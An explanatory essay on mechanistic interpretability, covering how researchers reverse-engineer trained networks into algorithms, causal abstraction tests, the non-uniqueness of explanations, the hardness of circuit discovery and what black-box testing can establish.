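# Reverse-engineering trained AI models into algorithms and data structures: what full understanding would require

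## What is inside a trained model, and what it would mean to read it as a program

A neural network is a computer program made mostly of multiplications and additions. Engineers choose how to arrange the arithmetic, but the numbers in it come from training, an automatic procedure that adjusts them until the network's outputs are good. The finished network may translate text or write software, but its makers can inspect every number in it and still not know what method it uses.

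Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out that method from the numbers. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a review by Bereska and Gavves (2024), describes the field's aim as a complete specification of a network's computation, perhaps "as explicit as pseudocode", the informal notation programmers use to write down a procedure. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that for decades most people thought this impossible, and names Chris Olah as one of the first to attempt it systematically. Olah explains the motive in an interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. He says that no person can write a program that classifies images or translates text well, yet people can train networks to do both, so the networks must contain methods that nobody has written down.

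### A network small enough to work by hand

The basic component of a network is the neuron, or unit. A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a number called the bias, and passes the total through a simple function. The result is the neuron's activation. A common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Weights and biases (researchers often call both "weights") stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with the input.

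Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, work through a network with two inputs, two neurons in the middle and one output. Neurons between input and output go by the name of hidden neurons. Each input is 0 or 1, and the network computes:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1)
y  = ReLU(h1 - 2*h2)
```

Six weights and three biases fix everything this network does. There are four possible inputs:

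| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is on, a function called "exclusive or". The formulas also show how the network computes it. The first hidden neuron counts the inputs that are on. The second is above zero only when both are on. The output neuron takes the count and subtracts two if both inputs are on. This description is a reverse-engineered account of the whole network, and it covers inputs that are not in the table. If both inputs are 0.5, for example, the count is 1, the second neuron stays at zero, and the output is 1. Someone who had concluded from the four rows alone that the network checks whether its inputs differ would have expected 0.

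Lecture slides from Trinity College Dublin describe the same network as "OR" but not "AND", where the first neuron is active when at least one input is on and the second when both are. This is correct, but it leaves out that the first neuron's activation rises to 2 when both inputs are on. So even a network of nine numbers has two readable descriptions, one coarser than the other.

### Layers, training and attention

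Neurons that work side by side on the same inputs form a layer, and large networks stack many layers. In the example above, the textbook gives the weights. In practice, developers start from random weights, run the network on an example and measure the error in its output. A procedure called backpropagation then calculates which small change to each weight would reduce that error. Software makes the changes and repeats the cycle an enormous number of times, and no step in the cycle specifies a method for the task.

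In the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. After "so long and thanks for", a good model gives a high probability to "all" and a low one to "of". Jurafsky and Martin (2026) report that one such model, Llama 3.1 405B, has 405 billion weights and biases and was trained on over 15 trillion tokens. The largest models have many trillions of weights and biases.

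Nearly all of these models are transformers, in which every token position has its own running list of activations. Feedforward layers and attention layers alternate in adding to this list. Feedforward layers work much like the small network above and process one position at a time. Attention layers move information between positions. For each position, an attention layer takes a weighted average of information from positions in the text (in most language models, only the same position and earlier ones), and the content of the text determines the proportions. Slides from Rose-Hulman (2024) reproduce a standard illustration in which the position of the word "it" draws heavily on the position of "animal", the noun it refers to. The usual name for these proportions, "attention weights", is confusing because they are activations, which the network calculates afresh for each text.

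### The comparison with a compiled program

A programmer writes source code with meaningful names, and a compiler translates it into machine code, a long string of numerical instructions without the names. People who have only the machine code, such as security researchers, sometimes have to work backwards from it to figure out what the program does. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss et al., 2021) compared the study of neural networks to this kind of reverse engineering, and *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) developed the comparison in detail.

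| Compiled program | Neural network | In the small example |
|---|---|---|
| Machine code | Weights | The nine numbers |
| Processor that runs the code | Architecture | Two layers of ReLU neurons |
| Contents of memory during a run | Activations | The values of h1 and h2 |
| Variable | Feature | "How many inputs are on" |
| Subroutine | Circuit | The whole network, computing "exclusive or" |

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out one computation. The row for circuits is an addition to Olah's table, but it follows the same logic.

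Olah draws two conclusions from the comparison. One is that people could understand a large network by reading its weights, if they can learn how. A network with thirty on-off inputs has more than a billion possible combinations of them, and each further input doubles the number, so nobody can understand a large network by going through every case. Reverse engineers have the same problem with ordinary software and avoid it by reading the code, which is a finite description of what the program does in every case. A network's weights are also a finite description of what it does.

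The other conclusion is that understanding the variables has to come before understanding the operations on them. A reader cannot interpret a line of code such as "y = x + 5" without knowing what x and y stand for, or the weight of −2 in the small network without knowing that it connects "both inputs are on" to the output. A reverse engineer therefore has to divide the program's memory into variables and find out what each one holds, and an interpretability researcher has to do the same with activations.

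Neurons often don't correspond one-to-one with variables. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a neuron that responds both to pictures of cats and to pictures of cars. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting their representations overlap. Olah concedes that "feature" is hard to define. Counting any function of the input would include arbitrary mixtures like "car or cat", while counting only properties that people can put into words would exclude anything a network represents for which people have no concept. Olah leans towards calling features the independent units into which a network's activations can be divided, but admits that this definition is fuzzy.

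Data structures and algorithms in a network can both be defined in terms of features. A data structure is a layout for information, like an address book with one field for the name and another for the street. In a network, it is the way the activations hold a set of features. Olah's example is the list of numbers that stands for a word. One direction might record whether the word is singular or plural and another whether it is male or female, so the list works like a record with separate fields. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure, and in a network it is a sequence of operations on features that the weights carry out. Voss and colleagues show one in InceptionV1, an image classifier, where a neuron that responds to cars has weights that favour windows in the upper part of its input and wheels below them. The procedure is to detect windows, detect wheels, and report a car if the windows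 are above the wheels.

Software reverse engineers rely on the fact that machine code comes from source code somebody wrote. In *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda recorded a conversation with Itay Yona, a reverse engineering specialist, who advised thinking about the program as its programmer would have, since the compiler adds a lot of irrelevant complexity. The comparison is weakest here, because a trained network has no programmer in this sense. Pseudocode for it would be its first source code, and nothing guarantees that a short, tidy version exists.

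Ordinary software also stores its inputs in standard formats. If the part of a program that handles images multiplies a lot of floating-point numbers (numbers with fractional parts), Yona can guess that it is decompressing a picture. Finding out how a network represents anything takes far more work, which Nanda calls a big difference between the two fields.

Olah and Yona also draw somewhat different lessons from software. Olah is encouraged that people can often eventually understand very large programs, such as operating systems. Yona says that professionals rarely try to recover a whole program and would consider it a massive waste of time. For instance, someone trying to get past Photoshop's serial-number check would pause the program at every point where it can create a pop-up window, enter a wrong number to see which of those points it reaches, and read only the code around that point.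 Experience with software is thus good evidence that people can find and understand a chosen part of a large system, but much weaker evidence that they can understand the whole system.

### Marr's three levels

Reverse-engineering a network means describing it at a particular level, and researchers usually specify that level using a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr. Marr (1982) argued that fully understanding any information-processing machine takes three kinds of explanation, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register.

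The top level is what the machine computes and why. The register adds, and addition is the right operation because shoppers expect that buying nothing costs nothing, that the order of the goods doesn't matter, and that returning an item cancels its price. The middle level is how the machine does the computation, which includes a representation and an algorithm. A register might represent prices as decimal digits and add them column by column from the right, carrying when a sum exceeds nine. The bottom level is the physical device that carries out the algorithm. Different devices can carry out the same one, so a child with a pencil can follow the same steps as the register's wires and transistors.

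For the small network, the top level is "exclusive or", the middle level is "count the inputs that are on, and subtract two if both are", and the bottom level is the nine numbers and the chip that multiplies them. Reverse-engineering starts from the bottom level, where everything is known, and tries to recover the middle one. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) points out that without such work, we can say only that the lists of activations are the representation and that running the network is the algorithm. The paper divides the research into the study of what a network represents and the study of what operations it performs on those representations. This is the same as the distinction between data structures and algorithms.

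Marr's discussion of numerals shows why the two belong together. Thirty-seven is 37 in decimal notation, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Decimal notation makes it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten and hard to see whether it is a power of two. Binary does the opposite, and Roman numerals make multiplication hard. Any representation makes some information explicit and the rest harder to recover. The hidden neurons of the small network hold the same values for the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), so later layers can use the count but cannot recover which of the two inputs was on.

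Marr also warned against inferring algorithms from measurements of nerve cells before understanding clearly what the system needs to compute. This applies to language models too. Researchers know the training task is predicting the next token, but that task includes arithmetic, translation and recalling facts, so they have to choose one of these before looking for the algorithm behind it.

### What researchers ask, and how they go about answering

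Black-box testing examines only a model's outputs for chosen inputs. *Evaluation and Interpretability, Pt. II*, a university lecture (Mueller, 2026), gives the example of a classifier that only checks a sentence for words such as "great" and "hate". A few correct verdicts on film reviews cannot show whether a classifier does this or weighs the whole sentence.

Interpretability researchers try to get further than this, though not always by reverse-engineering. Some try to build models that people can read from the outset, such as a short list of rules. Others try to explain why a finished model made a particular decision, typically with a saliency map, which marks the parts of a picture that most affected an image classifier's output. According to Davies and Khakzar, this second kind of work got most of the attention before large general-purpose models arrived. Mechanistic interpretability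 researchers study how a model solves a whole class of problems, such as adding any two numbers, whereas a saliency map would show only which digits mattered in a single sum.

The survey *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey et al., 2025) divides reverse engineering into three steps: decomposing the network into parts, describing what the parts do, and validating the descriptions.

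The small network is trivial to decompose because each hidden neuron is a sensible part. Large networks have neurons that respond to unrelated things, such as cats and cars, so we have to divide them into other parts. Finding those parts has become its own research area.

A description of a part has to cover both what makes it active and what it does to the rest of the network. The second hidden neuron, for example, becomes active when both inputs are on, and it pushes the output down. In larger networks, such descriptions can be wrong in subtle ways. Voss and colleagues multiplied the weights of successive layers in InceptionV1 to see how neurons affect others two layers later. Certain neurons excited the neurons that detect boundaries between objects in some contexts and inhibited them in others. The two effects cancelled out in the multiplied weights, so the earlier neurons appeared to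 have almost no influence on the boundary detectors.

Researchers validate the description by testing its predictions. The most direct test is an intervention, in which the researcher changes an internal value during a run and observes the output. If the second hidden neuron's only effect is to subtract two when both inputs are on, then holding it at zero should make the network count the inputs that are on. With both inputs on, the output should be 2, and the formula gives 2 − 2 × 0 = 2.

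Researchers can also work in the opposite direction, starting with a concept and looking for the part of the network that represents it. They might train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from a language model's activations whether each word is a noun or a verb. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it. Testing whether it does also requires an intervention.

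## What would count as full understanding, and whether the answer is unique

Anyone can check the description of the small "exclusive or" network against its nine numbers. No such description exists for a large language model, so researchers have had to decide in advance what would count as one. Their proposed standards differ in how many inputs a description must cover and how closely it must follow the steps between input and output.

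According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, people understand a network if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. The second condition can be met with much less knowledge, for example by finding and removing the cause of one unwanted behaviour, whereas predicting behaviour on arbitrary inputs requires a description of the whole network.

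Prediction alone is also too weak a test of understanding, since anyone can predict a network's output perfectly by running it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore tie understanding to compression. An explanation should be shorter than the list of behaviours it accounts for. It should also help a person follow those behaviours, because a short description, such as a zip file, can still be hard to understand.

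Explanations also differ in scope. Saying that the second hidden neuron cancelled the first explains the small network's output for (1, 1) but not for the other three inputs. A global description covers every input. Much research falls in between and describes how a network does one task.

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They looked for the circuit that completes sentences like "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a coin to", where the right answer is "Anna". They wanted the circuit to be faithful, complete and minimal. A faithful circuit does the task about as well as the whole network, even when researchers neutralise everything outside it. A complete circuit includes every part the network uses for the task, and a minimal one includes nothing else.

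A faithful circuit can be incomplete. Suppose a network has a main route to the answer and a backup route. A circuit containing only the main route can do the task, but anyone relying on it would wrongly expect the network to fail without that route. Wang and colleagues therefore tested completeness by removing the same parts from the circuit and the full network and comparing the damage.

Even if a circuit gets every answer right, the explanation of how it works may be wrong. A calculator and a printed table of sums, for example, give the same answers by different means. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if its outputs match the network's, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match as well. Reverse engineering needs explanatory faithfulness, so it needs a way to compare intermediate steps.

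### Matching a network to an algorithm

The most developed way to compare them is causal abstraction, a formal relation between a network and a simpler program. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, introduce it with a network that adds three numbers between 0 and 9. Perhaps it works like this:

```
s = a + b
y = s + c
```

If so, some location in the network stores s. To test this, a researcher runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and records the activations at that location. The researcher then runs the network on (1, 2, 3), but overwrites the location with the recorded activations. In the program, the same operation sets s to 9, and the output is 9 + 3 = 12. Other hypotheses about the location lead to other outputs:

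| What the location holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| a + b | 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 |
| Only a | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| The total, a + b + c | 4 + 5 + 6 = 15 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |

This operation is called an interchange intervention. A single output of 12 could be luck, but the 1,000 possible inputs form a million ordered pairs that can be tested. If the network matches the program on every pair, and a similar test succeeds for the location of c, then the program is an abstraction of the network.

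Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give the general definition. They treat both the network and the program as causal models, meaning sets of variables with a rule for computing each variable from others. An intervention overrides some of these rules, for instance by holding a variable at a fixed value. Call the network L and the program H. A researcher assigns each variable of the program its own group of network variables, along with a function that reads the program variable's value off the group's activations. Together, these functions form a map τ from states of the network to states of the program. A second map, ω, turns interventions on the network into interventions on the program. The program is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

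```
τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))
```

Intervening on the network, running it and translating the result must give the same outcome as translating the intervention first and then running the program. Parts of the network can remain outside every group, so the program can be much simpler than the network.

Nobody can try every intervention on a large network, so researchers sample pairs of inputs and count matches. The result is interchange-intervention accuracy, or IIA. For a program variable X and a set D of input pairs (b, s),

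```
IIA = (1/|D|) × Σ [ L_X←s(b) = H_X←s(b) ]
```

Here, L_X←s(b) is the network's output on input b when the activations at X's location are replaced with those from input s, and H_X←s(b) is the program's output after the same swap. The square brackets equal 1 if the two outputs match and 0 otherwise. An IIA of 1 means the network's output matched the program's for every sampled swap.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, applied this test to a real language model. They trained GPT-2 small until it could add three numbers from 1 to 10 without errors, then searched each layer for the separate numbers, the partial sums and the total. Single neurons rarely hold such variables, so they used distributed alignment search, which learns how to rotate the axes used to describe the activations so that the swaps work along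 some of the new axes.

Pîslar and colleagues could locate each of the three numbers separately up to the fourth layer, but only the total at layer 11. In the layers between, every partial sum fit the results of some swaps but not others. The sum a + b fit better than b + c or a + c, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so information about a, but not c, is available when it processes b. The two-line program above is therefore a partly correct description of how this model adds.

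One hypothesis, that the network computes the total in a single step and copies it to the output, was perfectly accurate at every layer because it specifies almost nothing about how the network adds. Pîslar and colleagues therefore also measure a description's strength, which is the number of inputs for which it specifies some intermediate step. They combined several programs into one that switches between them depending on the input. At any given level of accuracy, the combined program covered more inputs than a single program did, but stronger descriptions still tended to be less accurate.

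Interchange interventions can also show whether the first hidden neuron of the "exclusive or" network counts the inputs that are on or, as in the coarser description, only detects that at least one is on. The neuron's value on (1, 1) is 2. Copying that value into a run on (0, 1), where the second neuron is at zero, makes the output 2. The counting description predicts 2 and the coarser one predicts 1, so only the counting description passes. But if the researcher checks only whether the output is above zero, both descriptions pass every possible swap. Whether an explanation counts as correct therefore depends on how precise it has to be, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that this depends on what the explanation is for. Guaranteeing that a system is safe requires a more precise explanation than steering it roughly.

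*Causal Scrubbing* (Chan et al., 2022) describes a related test. An interchange intervention usually puts in a different value and checks that the output changes as predicted, whereas causal scrubbing puts in values that the hypothesis treats as equivalent and checks that the network performs as well as before. If a location stores only a + b, replacing its activations on (1, 2, 3) with its activations on (3, 0, 8) should leave the output at 6, since a + b is 3 for both inputs. Parts that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant can take their activations from any input. The researcher makes these replacements throughout the network and measures how much of its performance remains. A hypothesis that treats nothing as equivalent or irrelevant permits no replacements and passes automatically, so here too a good score means little unless the hypothesis makes strong claims.

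Geiger, Harding and Icard classify this kind of resampling as a form of interchange intervention. Mediation analysis measures how much of an input's effect on the output passes through chosen neurons, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) shows that it is a special case of the same theory. So several tests that researchers developed separately share one definition of success.

### How long a full description would be

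A description that predicts everything a language model does has to include the facts the model has memorised. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated how many facts fit in a model in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (2024). They trained models on biographies they had invented by drawing birth dates, employers and other details at random, so they knew how many bits of information the biographies contained. (One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers.) The models stored about 2 bits per parameter (a weight or bias) when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

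At 2 bits each, 100 billion parameters would hold up to 200 billion bits, or 25 gigabytes. A long book is about one megabyte of plain text, so that is about 25,000 books. Morris and colleagues later estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (2025), which would raise the total to 45 gigabytes. The two estimates agree fairly well, given that Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings and counted all the information the models retained, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts that a model could recall.

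Both figures are for a model filled to capacity, and a real model may store less. They also come from random data. Real facts have patterns that random data lacks, so a description of them could be somewhat shorter. But no notation would reduce 25 gigabytes of unrelated facts to something a person could read. If full understanding means that one person knows everything in the model, no one can fully understand a large model.

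Software engineers separate code from data, so someone can understand a phone directory program completely without reading the entries. A full description of a language model could similarly consist of an account of its algorithms, an account of how it stores and retrieves facts, and a very long table that only a computer reads. People would need to understand the first two parts. Nobody has a good estimate of how long those would be, and the figures for memorised data do not provide one.

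However, networks may not separate facts from procedures so neatly, since the same weights can help both to recall facts and to carry out procedures. Many things a model learns are also partly fact and partly procedure, such as the rule that English nouns form the plural with "s" and its exceptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that some networks memorise answers or rely on many faulty rules of thumb. An accurate account of such a network would be long and would reveal no general method, because the network doesn't use one.

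Description length is one measure of understanding. Researchers who study very small networks have also used the length of a mathematical proof about the network's accuracy.

### Several explanations of one network

Statisticians call a model identifiable if data can determine its parameters uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in the same sense. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or". The network was small enough for them to go through the possible explanations by computer.

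The researchers deleted neurons and connections in every possible combination and found 85 different circuits that still gave the right answer every time. For each circuit, they then listed the ways to label its neurons as logic gates, such as "and" or "or", that were consistent with the activations. They found an average of 536 labellings per circuit, and more than 45,000 altogether.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm. "Exclusive or" can be computed as "at least one, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". They counted 56 such formulas with up to three levels of gates. They tested two algorithms by hand and found 159 places in the network where one or the other passed every interchange intervention, with at least one place for each algorithm.

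A single counterexample is enough to prove that these tests do not guarantee a unique explanation. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

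Having several valid explanations of the same network may not be a problem. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient. Méloux and colleagues consider this approach reasonable if explanations only have to predict and control a network's behaviour. Many of their competing explanations also differ only in where in the network they place an algorithm, which hardly matters to someone who just wants to know what the algorithm is.

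The disagreements do matter when explanations lead to different predictions. Two accounts of the hand-worked "exclusive or" network agreed on all four rows of its table but disagreed about the input (0.5, 0.5). In such cases a further test can settle the question, so part of the ambiguity comes from testing too little. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests, including showing that the parts left out of an explanation have no effect. They doubt that preferring the smallest circuit would solve the problem, since a completely different explanation might need only one more neuron. They admit that large language models might behave differently from their tiny networks, but argue that somebody would have to show why.

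### Matching any algorithm to any network

Distributed alignment search uses only rotations to translate activations into variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allowed any reversible translation, meaning one that keeps different patterns of activations different. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that solves the task, so passing the test no longer shows which algorithm a network uses.

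The main idea of the proof depends on two of its assumptions. The first is that different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so a layer's activations always identify the input. A complicated enough translation can therefore work out the input, compute the algorithm's intermediate values from it, and present these values as if the network had stored them. The second is that every layer has some pattern of activations that leads to each possible output. After a swap, the translation can look up the output that the algorithm requires and convert the result back into a pattern that produces it, so the algorithm's work is attributed to the network even though the translation does it.

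The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued decades ago that almost any object runs almost any program if the rules for matching physical states to program states are loose enough. David Chalmers replied that the object's parts must also have the right causal relations to one another. Sutter and colleagues show that even a causal test can become trivial if the matching rules are unrestricted.

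They also showed that it can happen in practice, using Pythia, a family of small language models, and a task like the one with Anna and Tom. With a flexible translation, itself a neural network, IIA was almost perfect even for untrained models with random weights. It was also high for models too small to learn the task. With a rotation, IIA for the largest model they tested, with 410 million parameters, rose during training roughly as the model's own performance did, and came close to perfect only at the end. Sutter and colleagues say that this inclines them to trust rotations, but that they cannot justify the intuition formally.

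Researchers can respond by restricting the translation in advance. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that the objects are the same within both pairs or different within both. Researchers could not find the expected variables in separate groups of neurons, but rotating the activations was enough to reveal them. A rotation is linear, so it can mix activations in fixed proportions but cannot carry out the task's logic by itself.

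This works only if networks store variables linearly, and they don't always. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small recurrent networks (networks that read a sequence one item at a time) that store each position in a sequence at its own order of magnitude, and no rotation separates the positions. They know of no confirmed case in which a large language model non-linearly stores a variable that affects its behaviour. Sutter and colleagues think the evidence for non-linear storage in neural networks generally is strong. If they are right, researchers who use only rotations would miss real variables, but allowing any transformation would lead them to find variables that aren't there.

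Testing a translation on new inputs can show whether it has only learned to imitate the algorithm on particular examples. Sutter and colleagues found this when they trained a flexible translation on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, where its accuracy was low. Geiger, Harding and Icard think explanations should be judged by this kind of test. They accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some translation can match to it, but they hold that an algorithm explains something only if it helps predict what the network will do in new cases. For example, if a model judges whether a price lies between two limits, a variable found with dollar prices should also predict the model's answers for prices in Turkish lira.

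This is a convincing reply to the theorem, but it gives up some of the appeal of causal abstraction, whose original definition was meant to give a precise yes or no. With the additional requirement, researchers have to decide which new inputs count, and a translation may pass on all of those and fail on others. The approach still rules out explanations that only fit the examples used to find them.

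### The cost of finding a circuit

Even where a good explanation exists, finding it may take too long. Attention layers consist of units called heads, and GPT-2 small has 144 of them. These heads form about 2 × 10⁴³ different subsets, so nobody can test every possible circuit.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham asked whether a cleverer method could avoid this search. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), they studied many versions of the problem, such as finding the smallest circuit that reproduces a network's output, in simple feedforward networks. They found that many versions are NP-hard or harder. A method that quickly solved every case of one of these would also lead to fast methods for thousands of other problems, and computer scientists believe no such methods exist. Many versions stay hard even when researchers accept an approximate answer,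 or when certain features of the network or circuit are small.

Such proofs start with a problem that computer scientists already know to be hard, such as finding a large group of people at a party who all know one another. They then describe how to translate any guest list into a neural network that has a small circuit exactly when the party contains such a group. A fast way to find small circuits would therefore also be a fast way to find these groups.

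The networks in these proofs are contrived, and hardness results concern the worst case. Programs that schedule flights or check computer chips routinely solve large instances of NP-hard problems because practical instances have helpful structure. Training may give neural networks such structure too, but the proofs mean that success on some networks does not guarantee success on the next one.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham show that some less demanding versions of the problem are easy. One is to find a working circuit with at least one part it cannot do without. If researchers delete the network's parts one at a time in a fixed order, the network works at the start and fails by the end, so at some point a single deletion must break it. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a point in about 20 tests for a network with a million parts. The circuit left just before that deletion may still contain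 many unnecessary parts.

### Whether people could follow the explanation

An explanation could be unique, accurate and easy to find, and still be incomprehensible to humans. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability depends on assuming this won't happen, an assumption they call explanatory optimism. The strong form is that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of a system like a neural network, given enough time, good explanations and tools such as external memory. The weak form is that they can understand most of what is important.

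The assumption would be false if networks relied heavily on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which matter to a network's computation but which no amount of translation or teaching would make clear to a human. A network may also use many concepts that people merely lack at present, some of which they can learn, as they learn new concepts in mathematics. Researchers can work around alien concepts if they are rare or unimportant, but if they are common, most of the field's work would end in descriptions that nobody understands.

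Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue that the assumption is true, but call for other researchers to make it precise and then prove or refute it. There is some encouraging evidence from small networks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a small transformer that learned a form of addition in which sums wrap around, as hours do on a clock. It used a method based on waves, and researchers understood this method only in retrospect. People don't add this way, but the method was not alien in the strict sense. Still, one network trained on a mathematical task is weak evidence about systems that learn from most of the text on the internet.

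The assumption also covers only models, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that people usually deal with larger systems, in which a model uses tools, searches for information or works with other models. Much of what such a system does may depend on how its parts interact. Someone could understand every trader and still not understand the market, and in the same way, a full description of a model's weights would not fully describe the system.

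### What a finding entitles researchers to claim

In practice, researchers have partial findings about parts of networks and have to judge what follows from them. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose a way to make that judgment in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. They compare mechanistic interpretability with neuroscience, where researchers have spent decades learning how easily a striking observation can lead to the wrong conclusion.

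They propose questions to ask before making a stronger claim. Suppose a researcher finds a direction in a model's activations that tracks a + b. The result may depend on how the researcher measured it, so other measurements should agree. The sum may also be spread over a larger pattern, in which case a single direction is the wrong thing to study. The model may represent the sum without using it, so the researcher needs to intervene on the direction and check whether the output changes. A change would show that the direction matters, but not what it does.

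Hu and colleagues illustrate this last point with zebra finches. When experimenters suddenly silence a certain brain region, the bird's song breaks down immediately, but when they destroy the region permanently, the song recovers. The sudden failure came partly from disturbing other regions that normally receive its signals. In language models, the opposite problem arises because later parts of the model sometimes compensate after researchers disable an attention head. A small effect on the output therefore does not prove that the head was unimportant.

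Once researchers know what several parts of a network do, they can ask how those parts depend on one another, and then which aspects of the explanation stay the same in other conditions. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that the algorithm in a circuit can remain fairly stable across training and across models of different sizes, even when different components carry it out. This suggests that where many circuits fit equally well, researchers can look for what the circuits have in common and check whether it reappears in separately trained networks, which is a more modest aim than finding the one correct explanation of a single network.

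The proposal is a guide to reasoning and has no formal rules for how much evidence is enough. Hu and colleagues expect researchers to go through the questions repeatedly and revise earlier answers, including the choice of what to study. They do not say when a network counts as fully understood.

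## What testing from outside and laws of training can establish

Developers have built powerful language models without an explanation that meets any of these standards. They have relied mostly on trial and error to choose how to train a model and to judge the result.

Engineers can choose how to train a model, and testers can evaluate it, without knowing how it works. Before a large training run, engineers choose the size of the network, the mixture of texts, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. They try different choices, score the resulting models on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions), and keep the choices that score best. Testers then evaluate the final model with black-box tests, which use only its inputs and outputs.

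Choosing the model with the highest score partly rewards luck. Suppose twenty training methods all produce models that answer 80% of questions correctly, and developers test each model on its own random set of 1,000 questions. Chance typically moves a score by about 1.3 percentage points, so the best of the twenty will score about 82.4% on average. The winner looks like an improvement although it is no better than the others. A second test on fresh questions would expose the mistake, but if the winner passed, the developers still wouldn't know why its method worked.

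### The dispute over alchemy

In December 2017, the Google researcher Ali Rahimi made this a public controversy. He and Ben Recht had won an award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for a paper from ten years earlier. In his acceptance speech, Rahimi said that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). He granted that alchemy had worked and led to many inventions, but he complained that researchers were accumulating tricks without understanding why they worked. According to *Google AI Expert*, a news report on his later proposals, Rahimi thought AI had become too important to society for such a slapdash approach.

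Yann LeCun of Facebook replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that the charge was insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He wrote that understanding is good, but so is inventing new techniques, and that engineering has almost always come before theory, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics. He also objected to using only methods that researchers understand theoretically, which he compared to looking for lost keys where the light is good instead of where they fell. The blog post *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) takes its title from this comparison.

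The two sides disagreed less than the exchange suggests. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht said they used "alchemy" to mean a method that gets practical results, and that nobody wants less understanding. The history LeCun cited supports building things before a theory exists, but it doesn't show that engineers can do without one indefinitely, since thermodynamics went on to explain much more than steam engines.

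*Looking for car keys under the streetlight* also compares alchemy with early cryptography. Early cryptographers often trusted a cipher because nobody they knew had broken it, and many such ciphers later failed. A machine learning system that has passed every test so far is in a similar position.

Rahimi and colleagues later proposed ways to make trial and error more informative, such as deleting the parts of an algorithm one at a time to see whether it still works. This can show which parts matter, but not what they do. In April 2026, Simon, Kunin and colleagues wrote in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that training and using large models "remains more alchemy than science".

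### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of its uses, and testers try n uses that they pick independently and at random. The chance that they see no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find out what 10,000 clean tests prove, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

```
(1 - p)^10,000 = 0.05
p = 1 - 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.0003
```

A run of 10,000 tests without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time if the true failure rate were above about 3 in 10,000. Statisticians therefore call 3 in 10,000 an upper bound with 95% confidence. For any large number of tests without a failure, the bound is roughly 3 divided by that number.

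The same formula gives the chance that 10,000 tests miss a fault completely:

| True failure rate | Chance of seeing no failure in 10,000 tests |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% |

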